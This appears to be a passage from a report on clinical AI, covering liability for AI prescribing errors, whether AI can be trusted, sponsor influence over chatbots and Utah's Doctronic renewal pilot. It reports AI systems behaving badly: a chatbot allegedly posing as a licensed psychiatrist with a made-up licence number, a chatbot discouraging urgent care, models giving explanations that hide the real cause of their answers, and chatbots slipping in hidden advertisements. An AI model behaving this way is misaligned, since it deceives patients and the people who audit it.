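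Feedback about accuracy has had the largest measured effect, though in a study outside medicine. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no better at resisting the inaccurate chatbot than the accurate one.

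Trust in these chatbots started high and fell when people saw mistakes. Patients seldom see mistakes, for the reasons Arrow gave, and even a doctor may not learn for months that a diagnosis was wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors should first practise on a library of cases showing where the system is strong and weak, which would give them feedback before any patient was at risk.

Displaying the AI's confidence is more promising than explaining its answer. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which it brought users' trust closer to the AI's accuracy and reduced over-reliance. But it helps only to the extent that the confidence figures are accurate. A doctor who double-checked only the answers below 90% confidence would have missed three-quarters of GPT-6 Sol's errors on the examination questions in the previous section.

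Doctors can also commit to their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which should stop its suggestion from steering how they read the case, but the evidence for this is mixed. Chanda's physicians answered first and still abandoned about a third of their right answers when CORA contradicted them. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, reviewed in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first or second opinion.

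Having doctors answer before they see the AI's recommendation may not improve their decisions, but it records what they would have done alone. A hospital can then check whether its supervising doctors correct the AI's errors more often than they overrule it when it is right. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans they examine, and a hospital could test supervising doctors in a similar way. Software would occasionally show a doctor a recommendation with a known error, block it from reaching a patient, and immediately tell the doctor whether they had caught it. About 90 planted errors would be enough to estimate one doctor's catch rate to within ten percentage points.

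## Who answers when an AI clinician causes harm?

A patient who trusts a doctor expects the doctor to answer for a serious mistake. When an autonomous AI system makes the mistake, there may be no doctor to answer for it, and nobody can sue a model. But accountability serves several purposes, and some of them don't require finding a person who made the error.

### What accountability is for

Compensation is the simplest part of answering for harm. An injured patient may need treatment and may have lost earnings, so someone with money must have a legal duty to pay. When a doctor causes the harm, the doctor's insurer usually pays, and a software company's insurer could do so just as well.

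Accountability also deters carelessness. A model has no savings or career to lose, but its maker can lose money and its reputation. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test its product properly. The threat may be weaker than it is for a doctor, because a large company can treat a few payouts as a minor expense. Holding someone accountable also has no deterrent effect if they could not have prevented the harm.

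An unfit clinician may be easier to remove when it is software. Licensing boards may be slow to act on a doctor's record of malpractice claims, whereas a company can withdraw a model from every clinic on the same day. However, the company may hesitate because withdrawal also takes the model away from patients it serves well.

It is less clear who could force the company to act, since a chatbot has no medical licence to revoke. Pennsylvania is testing whether a state can do so through the courts. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies, accusing the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, after one of its chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The state wants a court order to stop this, and its case does not depend on proving that any patient was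 injured.

An injured patient may also want to know what went wrong and whom to blame. Logs can help with the explanation, but it is hard to blame anyone when no person made the decision.

### One injury, three defendants

Suppose a 62-year-old woman has taken the cholesterol drug simvastatin for years. A specialist prescribes itraconazole for a fungal infection. Itraconazole greatly slows the body's removal of simvastatin, and simvastatin's label warns doctors never to combine them. Two days later she runs out of simvastatin and asks her clinic's autonomous AI system for a refill. Her record lists the itraconazole under a brand name, Sporanox. The system renews the simvastatin without any clinician seeing the request. Her muscle tissue breaks down, which damages her kidneys.

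To win a malpractice claim against her family doctor in the United States, the patient must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent doctor, and injured her as a result. The doctor owed her a duty but never saw the request, and had prescribed simvastatin long before she took itraconazole. She could argue that the doctor should not have let the system handle her prescriptions, but she would need an expert to testify that competent doctors would have refused.

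If the doctor had approved the renewal, the patient's claim would be much stronger, because the dangerous drug was in the record. American malpractice law holds physicians accountable whether or not they used AI (AJMC, 2026). The patient may also have a good claim against the specialist who prescribed the itraconazole or the pharmacist who dispensed both drugs.

A patient harmed by an AI clinician could base a claim against the clinic on vicarious liability, which makes an employer liable for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. But software is not an employee, and the law does not treat it as capable of negligence, so there may be no negligence for the clinic to be liable for. The patient would then have to show that the clinic itself was careless, perhaps because it bought the system without checking how it handled drug interactions.

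The patient could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. A product liability claim requires a defect in the product's design or warnings, and American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In many states she must also show that a safer design was feasible. That is easy here, because pharmacies have for decades used programs that check for drug interactions. It would be much harder if a language model had misjudged vague symptoms, because she would have to find an expert who could say how the company should have built the model differently.

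*AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, from the law firm Hogan Lovells, finds little case law on these questions. It adds that causation is hard to prove when many parties contribute to a decision and the software is opaque. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello says the courts have not settled whether an AI company takes on the prescribing doctor's responsibility, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

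### A death in Alabama

One of the few relevant rulings is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (available on FindLaw), which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023. In 2015 Josh Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic to find out whether he had inherited the heart defect that had killed his father. The clinic used a screening program from HeartWise. Clinic staff ran the tests, and HeartWise's software marked the results as normal or abnormal.

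The report classed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. Seventeen days later he died from a heart condition he had been born with.

The court cleared HeartWise of negligence. Its contract gave the clinic the final say over patients' care, so diagnosis was the doctors' job. Sampson's widow also had no evidence that the software had made a mistake. Her own cardiologist testified that the program was meant for people in their fifties and blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29. The court sent the negligence claims against the doctors back to the trial court. It also revived a fraud claim against HeartWise over its advertising, including a brochure that promised to spare patients "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis".

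The developer in the simvastatin case would find it harder to use HeartWise's defence, because nobody at the clinic made a decision about the renewal. The patient would also have the evidence that Sampson's widow lacked, since the system had received a record listing a forbidden drug. The fraud claim is a warning to any company that advertises its product as a doctor but describes it in the contract as only an aid.

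A patient harmed by a consumer chatbot may have no clinic to sue. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care and so delayed treatment for a blood clot in his lung, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). If the case reaches a judgment, it may settle some of the questions Mello describes.

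### American bills

State legislators introduced about 20 bills on AI liability in 2026, but none had become law by late July, when Manatt Health published its review and seven legislatures were still in session. In November the AMA was still calling for state and federal laws on the subject.

Two of the bills address supervised AI. One would extend malpractice to doctors who rely on AI negligently or excessively. The other would stop AI companies from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the system. A state could sensibly pass both, because a doctor can carelessly approve a bad recommendation that a company carelessly produced.

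Another bill, which failed, would have treated chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for injuries, even if they had taken reasonable care. In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn would require developers to take reasonable care, make them share liability with the organisations that deploy their systems, and let injured people sue.

### The European rules

European law on liability is about to become much clearer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product and does not require the patient to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

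If the simvastatin case happened in Europe with a system launched after that date, the patient would be in a stronger position.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is the software a product? | Courts disagree | Yes |
| Can the patient get the developer's evidence? | Usually, before trial | Yes, if the claim is plausible; if the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect |
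| What if the software is too complex for the patient to prove the defect? | The claim may fail | The court presumes a defect if one is likely, unless the developer disproves it |
| What if the pharmacist was also at fault? | In many states, the developer pays only part | The developer can still owe the patient the full amount |
| What if the contract makes the clinic responsible? | This helped HeartWise | The contract cannot limit what the developer owes the patient |

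The developer would still have some defences. It could pay less if the patient was partly to blame, for example because she hid that she was taking itraconazole. It could also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would fail for a well-known drug interaction, but a company might try it if a language model had an unexpected blind spot. The patient could reply that more testing would have found it.

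Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for defects that arise after a product reaches the market. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update the manufacturer controls, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that silently replaced a model would therefore be liable for defects in the new one. But releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies can fix faults without admitting liability.

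The European Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament wanted such rules back and a centre-right member said the existing AI Act was enough. One Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The revised directive already takes much the same approach to commercial software that injures a patient.

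### Doctors who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its maker.

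A doctor who supervises AI may miss most of its errors even when checking every case, and current law would still treat those misses as the doctor's own. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who argue that people assign too much responsibility to the operator of a technology because they see the operator as controlling it.

Doctors can also be blamed for disagreeing with AI. Bettelheim reports an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case, more than when the AI had missed it too. Fewer jurors blamed the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate.

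The jurors' reaction was partly reasonable, because a warning gives a doctor a reason to look again, and in both cases the warning was correct. But the experiment involved only patients who had the disease, and a radiologist never faces a jury for rejecting a hundred false alarms. If doctors fear being sued over the one time the AI was right, they may order a scan after every alarm. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

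It is sometimes fair to blame the supervising doctor, however. If a doctor had the simvastatin patient's full record on screen and enough time to read it, approving the renewal would have been careless. If the clinic expected 60 approvals an hour, or the screen showed only the AI's recommendation, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. A court could ask whether the doctor had the time, information and authority to stop the error.

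The AMA wants to move liability in this direction. In an issue brief, it argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm when so much of the technology is outside their control, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes its proposals:

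- The law would protect physicians from liability when AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of the product.
- AI companies would have to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The AMA represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in shielding them from liability. The effect of such a shield depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the instructions tell the doctor to check each recommendation, a doctor who approves them unread is not using the product as intended and should stay liable. But if approving with one click counts as intended use, the shield would remove one of the few reasons doctors have to check.

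### Developers who accept liability

Some companies have volunteered to take responsibility. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system LumineticsCore, states in a brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". It probably had a commercial reason, because it sells to clinics that have no eye specialist, and a family doctor who cannot interpret the images would be reluctant to answer for the result.

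That promise may cover less than patients expect. If LumineticsCore misses a patient's eye disease, the company could reply that the system performed as advertised, because its main trial also recorded some misses. A court might then not consider the system defective. The promise also does not address mistakes by the clinic, such as taking a blurred photograph or never booking the appointment the system recommends.

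Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, has bought malpractice insurance for its AI. The company says the policy ensures that the AI is held to a doctor's legal standard (Fortune, 2026). But courts and legislators set that standard, and liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable. Until a court decides what Doctronic owes a patient, the policy shows mainly that an insurer was willing to accept the risk at some price.

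Companies that supply general-purpose models seem less willing to accept liability. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between hospitals and the leading AI developers over who will be responsible for AI agents. He says the health care provider is still liable in most states. Contracts can add to the provider's burden through indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. The AMA's framework targets such clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

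### Insurance and no-fault funds

Developer liability helps patients only if the developer can pay, and correlated errors may lead to many claims at once. If the average award is $300,000, a $10 million insurance policy covers 33 patients. An update that injured 200 before anyone noticed would cost $60 million, which could bankrupt a small company. Regulators should therefore check how much insurance a company has, as well as whether it has any.

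Another option is a no-fault fund, which pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries this way, and the United States has a fund for vaccine injuries, paid for by a tax on each dose. A fund for AI prescribing could work the same way. If 1 renewal in 100,000 caused a serious injury and the average award was $300,000, a levy of $3 per renewal would cover the awards.

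A fund would spare patients most of the argument over whether the doctor, clinic or developer was responsible, although they would still have to show that the prescription caused the injury. Critics usually object that companies become careless when a fund pays for their mistakes. The fund could reduce this carelessness by charging each company according to its record, so that a company whose system had twice the rate of injuries would pay $6 per renewal. This would require good data on injuries, and an unsafe system might treat many patients before its levy rose.

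The European Union directive allows a narrower version. Member states may use compensation schemes, preferably not funded by public revenue, for people who cannot recover money because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

### Logs, memories and reasons

A doctor who is asked about a prescription six months later may not remember it. The notes may be brief, and knowing that the patient was injured can change what the doctor thinks they noticed at the time. A good log records the exact information the AI received, the version of the model and the answer it gave. This is usually better evidence of what happened than a doctor's memory.

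Investigators can also repeat the decision, which they can't do with a doctor. Suppose they run the simvastatin request 20 times and the system renews the drug every time. If they then change only "Sporanox" to "itraconazole" and the system refuses every time, they have strong evidence that it failed because it did not connect the brand name with the drug. They can then search the logs for other patients whose records use that brand name and warn them.

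This works only if the company has kept the old version of the model, with the same instructions and filters. The company also controls the logs, so an independent body or the clinic should hold a copy. A log records only what reached the system. If the specialist had never entered the itraconazole in the record, the log would look normal, while a doctor might remember the patient mentioning a new pill.

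The system may also have recorded reasons for its decision, such as "no interacting drugs found", but investigators should not assume that these reasons caused it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Doctors can also give sincere but mistaken reasons for their decisions, but with an AI, investigators can test the explanation by changing the fact it mentions and seeing whether the decision changes.

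Stated reasons are still useful as leads. "No interacting drugs found" suggests the system looked for interactions and missed one, so investigators would know to check how it reads drug names. But a court should give more weight to how the system behaves when someone changes its inputs than to the reasons it gives.

### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap" because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, so nobody has enough control over a harmful decision to deserve blame for it.

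One reply is that the makers decide whether to sell. A company that releases a prescribing system knows it cannot predict every answer, and it deserves blame if it tested the system too little or ignored early warnings. The simvastatin case leaves no real gap in responsibility, because any competent test would have included brand names.

There may still be nobody to blame when a company has tested its AI thoroughly and published its error rate, but the AI injures a patient through a rare fault that nobody foresaw. Medicine already has injuries like this, such as a rare reaction to a drug when neither the doctor nor the manufacturer did anything wrong. Patients injured in either way need an explanation and compensation, and strict liability or a no-fault fund could provide the compensation without proof that anyone was at fault.

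Some patients will still want to hear from a person who accepts responsibility, and an apology written by the model is unlikely to satisfy them. In the European Union, a named "qualified person" must certify each batch of a medicine before the manufacturer releases it. An AI developer could likewise name a physician to approve each version of its system and meet patients the system has injured. That physician would need the power to block a release, because otherwise the company would only have hired someone to take the blame.

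## Can an AI be trusted, or only relied on?

A patient may want a person to apologise for an AI's mistake, and accuracy alone cannot provide that. Some philosophers conclude that people can rely on an AI clinician but never trust it, however good it becomes. Others think this standard for trust is too strict, or that the difference between trust and reliance hardly matters.

### The argument from motives

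*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) compares two men who rely on someone else. Stan, a burglar, plans a break-in around Jane's habit of leaving home at nine every Monday. Brendan, who has a painful chronic illness, goes to the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Stan relies on Jane, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Baier would say that Brendan counts on his doctor's goodwill. For the political scientist Russell Hardin, Brendan trusts his doctor only if he believes that the doctor takes Brendan's interests into account because they are Brendan's.

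The argument against trusting AI then runs as follows:

1. Trusting someone takes more than expecting them to perform well. It also takes a belief that they have the right motives towards you, or that they have an obligation to you.
2. AI systems have no motives, so they cannot feel goodwill towards a patient.
3. They cannot have obligations either, because it makes no sense to blame them. If a system misses a fatal disease, people blame its designers, the doctor or the hospital.
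4. Patients can therefore rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, and calling it trustworthy can only mean that it is reliable.

The second premise seemed more plausible in 2020, when medical AI mostly classified images, than it does now that models pursue goals over many steps. But a model can pursue a goal without caring about the patient. Hardin wrote that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton" even if it were programmed to serve his interests.

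Hatherley also claims that a patient's trust creates an obligation for the doctor. In *Medical AI: is trust really the issue?*, Mainz (2023) disputes this. An unconscious patient trusts nobody, yet the emergency doctor still owes them care, so the duty seems to come from the doctor's role. But this objection doesn't show that AI can be trusted, because software cannot take on the duties of a role either.

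Hatherley worries most about what happens if AI becomes more accurate than doctors. Doctors would then have to defer to it, and patients would depend on it for the most important decisions. Brendan might still like his doctor, but he would no longer be trusting the doctor's judgement.

### When the doctor cannot check

In *Trust and Artificial Intelligence in the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, Buhr, Onder and colleagues (2025) accept that trust requires attitudes that it makes no sense to hold towards software. They ask how AI affects patients' trust in their doctors, and compare three systems by how well a doctor could judge each system's reliability.

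The first system highlights suspicious areas of skin. The doctor can examine the same mole and understand the criteria the system used, so using it may even strengthen the patient's trust. The second predicts how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress. The doctor cannot follow how it reached the prediction and may wait years to learn whether it was right. The third is a psychotherapy chatbot that works largely without a doctor, and a doctor can judge only whether its replies seem plausible.

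Buhr and colleagues call the problem in the last two cases a "reliability gap". Neither the patient nor the doctor can verify that the system works, so the patient relies on the doctor to vouch for it. As the system becomes more opaque and independent, the doctor has to vouch for more while knowing less about it.

This seems to ask too much of one doctor. Family doctors rely on studies of thousands of people, rather than their own checks, to know that a blood pressure drug prevents strokes. Researchers could also randomly assign several hundred patients to a therapy chatbot or to usual care and compare how many recover. A doctor with those results could honestly recommend the chatbot without being able to explain how it works. The gap remains only if nobody has done the study or the doctor can't access it.

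### Trust without motives

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò define trust without requiring the trusted party to have human motives. Simple trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something without controlling it. Reflective trust is a belief, based on reasons, that it is trustworthy. Paradigmatic trust combines the two. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* explains that a person with paradigmatic trust stops assessing the system only because past experience has justified doing so.

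A doctor might review 500 of an AI's repeat prescriptions, find them sound and stop reviewing every one. On this definition the doctor now trusts the AI, which matches how people ordinarily speak. Checking less saves the doctor time, but it can also go wrong. If the company replaces the model, the doctor may continue to skip checks even though the 500 prescriptions came from the old model.

*Intentional machines* also defends trust, arguing that AI systems carry human intentions. Suppose a developer adjusts a chatbot to send ten people with indigestion to hospital rather than miss one heart attack. The chatbot doesn't care about anyone, but it is cautious because the developer chose to make it so for patients' sake. This argument is plausible, though it suggests that the patient is trusting the developer rather than the chatbot.

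Mainz's main reply to Hatherley is that it doesn't matter if an AI cannot be trusted, because patients mostly need it to be accurate and consistent. Mainz compares the complaint to objecting that a vintage sports car doesn't love you back. This seems right for a program that measures tumours on a scan. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that recommends treatments, because the company behind it could secretly change its recommendations for profit, while a carmaker has no such control over where a vintage car goes.

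### Believing what nobody can explain

Even people who only want to rely on AI need a reason to believe its answers. Large models are opaque, meaning nobody can follow all the steps that lead to a result. One remedy is a second program that explains the first, perhaps by colouring the parts of a scan that affected the result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, object that this only moves the problem, because the doctor now has to trust that the second program has described the first correctly, even if the coloured scan looks convincing.

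They propose that a doctor can be justified in believing an AI's result without any insight into how it arose, as long as it came from a process that usually gives right results. This view is called computational reliabilism. For a program that calculates chemotherapy doses, four kinds of evidence would count:

- Tests compare its doses with known answers and real data.
- Robustness checks show whether its results depend on some quirk of the model.
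- Its history shows where earlier uses succeeded or failed.
- Experts judge its methods and results.

Robertson (2025) similarly argues in *AI, Trust and Reliability* that a good enough record can justify trusting AI that nobody can explain.

A success rate treats all errors alike. Suppose two dosing programs are each wrong once in 1,000 cases, but one errs by 5% and the other gives ten times the right dose. The philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that outrageous errors count against reliability however rare they are. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) responds to this objection. Testers can partly address the problem by giving more weight to dangerous errors. But a bizarre mistake may also mean that the program works differently from how everyone supposed, which would make its past success a weaker guide to how it will perform with unfamiliar patients.

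Whether a belief is justified also depends on who holds it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) describe a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%" in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*. A novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. They argue that reliability is a property of the person and the system together, and that the standard should be higher when an error could do more harm. Since most users cannot assess the evidence themselves, they have to depend on certification.

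Doctors who are justified in believing an AI's result can still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an AI that correctly detects a raised risk of dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both believe the AI and are trying to be safe. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors and patients to discuss what to do with even a reliable result. The case for such a discussion is strong when the options involve different risks, but much weaker when a patient wants to continue a drug that has suited them for years.

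### Aspirin and asthma

If doctors could use only treatments they can explain, they would have to give up some good ones. As *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* notes, the philosopher Alex John London thinks critics of opaque AI underestimate how often doctors already make decisions that nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

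Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that many women did just as well with less surgery.

Trials have since supported the use of aspirin and lithium, while many AI systems have not been tested in any. That is an objection to using untested AI, whether or not anyone can explain how it works. But even a successful trial justifies less confidence in an AI than in a drug. Every aspirin tablet contains the same compound, so a trial of some tablets is good evidence about the rest, whereas a language model's advice may change when a patient rewords a question or the company updates the model.

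Explanations can also reveal a fault before it harms anyone. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described how models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Their death rate was lower only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide who could go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Researchers could see the mistake in a model with readable rules but might have missed it in an opaque one.

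A trial might have exposed the fault too, but only after the hospital had sent some of those patients home. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them to more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". The pneumonia case partly supports them. An explanation can help developers find faults while they are building a system, but it can't replace testing the finished system.

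### Trusting the people behind it

Perhaps patients don't need to trust the AI if they can trust the hospital that chose it. Buhr and colleagues allow for this, since they think the use of an AI system can be trustworthy even though the system itself cannot. Patients seem to think this way too. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* reports interviews in which patients' trust in the AI grew out of good experiences with health professionals. One man, given the pseudonym Benjamin, mentioned successful treatment for a hernia, a knee and a shoulder.

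However, repairing a hernia well is poor evidence that a hospital can choose software well. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* warns that someone who trusts a good system for a bad reason is likely to trust a bad system too. Not every hospital starts with goodwill like Benjamin's, either. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* cites a survey in which US adults had little trust in health systems to use AI responsibly.

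To deserve this trust, a hospital would have to check what patients cannot. It would need evidence that the AI works for patients like its own, and would need to know when the model changes. Someone there must have enough time to notice when the system should be switched off and the authority to do it. Patients should know when an AI is making a decision about them and how to reach a person who can reconsider it.

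The hospital must also choose the system for the patients' benefit. A hospital, unlike the software, can betray its patients, for example by buying a less accurate system because the vendor offers a discount. Patients would then have a grievance against the hospital even if the software performed exactly as advertised.

A small clinic cannot run its own trials, so it will have to rely on a certifier, as Schmidt and Blatt expect. This works only if someone along the way has examined the evidence and had the power to reject the system. A person who asks a chatbot for advice at home may have only the company to rely on. The Council of Europe's *Emergent challenges in the doctor-patient relationship* argues that a doctor's moral obligations have not disappeared in such cases, but have spread to web portals, device makers and others.

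### Who can steer the advice?

Doctors have a duty to put their patients first, but they can have financial reasons not to. Many earn more when they do more procedures, and drug companies try to win their favor. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues found that doctors who had received even one industry-sponsored meal, typically costing less than $20, prescribed the promoted brand more often. Some of those doctors may have liked the drug already, but the companies presumably thought the meals were worth buying.

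A sponsor can't influence an AI with free lunches, as it might a doctor, but the AI's owner may want the sponsor's money. The owner can do far more damage than one disloyal doctor, because a single instruction can affect every patient. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Its owner, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions.

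The clearest medical case involves older software, a program that Practice Fusion supplied to American doctors for keeping patients' records. In 2020 the company admitted taking nearly $1 million in kickbacks from an opioid manufacturer to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more of the manufacturer's type of drug. The alert looked like ordinary clinical guidance. Practice Fusion paid $145 million to settle the criminal and civil cases.

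Advertisers have reason to want the same influence over chatbots. OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that is free for American doctors, earns money from advertising. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said they would not influence answers or appear near health topics. Users can see where an advertisement appears but cannot check whether it has influenced an answer. In a 2024 experiment by Brian Jay Tang and colleagues, 179 people used chatbots, some of which worked advertisements into their replies. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and preferred the replies with hidden advertisements.

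Insurers save money when patients use less care. In 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off elderly patients' rehabilitation against their doctors' advice. The company said it did not use the tool to decide coverage. That dispute concerns payment, but an insurer that gave its members a chatbot would have a similar reason to make it discourage expensive treatment.

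Governments can use the law to influence chatbots' answers. China's 2023 rules require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and another government could press companies to change the answers patients get about abortion or vaccines.

These cases show that companies have sold influence over clinical software, that one change can redirect a chatbot's answers, and that users may not notice. None of them involves a chatbot that secretly favoured a sponsor's drug.

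### Would a duty of loyalty be enough?

A law could require companies that give medical advice to put the patient's interests before their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold personal data, calling them "information fiduciaries" by analogy with doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors also owe duties to shareholders, which conflict with the duty to users when a company depends on advertising.

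The conflict is a good reason to ban particular payments as well as impose a general duty of loyalty. American law already forbids kickbacks for recommending care that federal programmes pay for, and prosecutors used that law against Practice Fusion. The law could likewise bar an AI clinician's provider from taking money from anyone whose products the AI might recommend. A court can establish that a payment was made more easily than it can decide whether a company was loyal.

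Someone still has to catch violations. Suppose two drugs are equally good and an AI recommends each half the time. After a secret deal, it recommends the sponsor's drug 55% of the time. No patient could notice the change, but an auditor who ran about 1,600 test cases on the old version and as many on the new one would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Software could answer that many cases in hours, far more than any doctor would agree to answer. Disloyalty may therefore be easier to detect in an AI than in a doctor, provided that auditors can test both versions with the same instructions that real patients' chatbots receive.

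The law would also have to define loyalty. A chatbot that agrees with whatever the patient believes is pleasant but not loyal, as the case of Joe Riley illustrates. A chatbot that recommends a cheap generic drug may serve the insurer and the patient equally well. Even a perfectly loyal provider can sell a system that misreads scans.

### Decisions that depend on the answer

A hospital can decide whether to let AI renew prescriptions without settling the philosophical dispute. Hatherley and Mainz could ask for the same trial, safety record and plan for compensating injured patients. The case for banning kickbacks doesn't depend on the dispute either, because patients need unbiased advice whether they trust its source or only rely on it.

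Whether an AI can be trusted or only relied on affects what companies should be allowed to say. If Hatherley is right, a chatbot that tells a frightened patient "I care about you" invites an expectation it cannot meet. A regulator who agreed could prohibit such claims even for a very accurate product. On Mainz's view, a regulator would have less reason to object unless the words led patients to follow bad advice.

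The dispute matters most when a health service considers replacing a human doctor with a more accurate AI. If only reliability matters, Brendan should welcome the change once his pain is under better control. If his relationship with his doctor is valuable in itself, he has lost something that better treatment may not make up for. Few patients would feel that loss when renewing a cholesterol prescription, but many might when they are dying or have lived with pain for 15 years. A health service that is unsure could keep human appointments for those patients and let them choose.

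## What has Utah's trial of AI prescribing shown?

Utah began its trial of AI prescribing with renewals, for which few patients would mind not seeing a doctor. Since January 2026, people in the state have been able to ask an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew drugs they already take. Doctors were still reviewing every renewal in August, although news reports often describe the system as prescribing on its own. The results published so far therefore come from a supervised system. They provide little evidence of how the AI would do without review, which is what the state most needs to know.

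### The agreement

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it run a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state waives specific rules for a limited time so that a company can test a new service. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign any waiver. In October 2025 the Office, the state's Division of Professional Licensing and Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

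The Division promised not to take action against Doctronic for letting AI authorise prescription renewals. The promise covers about 190 drugs, including blood pressure pills, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners. The AI may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic's application gave little evidence about prescription renewals. It cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on an existing medication. The company's two chief executives also co-wrote the study.

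### A renewal step by step

The agreement sets out what happens when a patient asks for a renewal:

1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name on the label is the patient's.
3. The system looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds patients' prescription histories. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
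4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent blood tests.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI approves the renewal, and the pharmacist can see that it came from an AI. If the case is complex, the information conflicts or something seems unsafe, the AI escalates it to a doctor.

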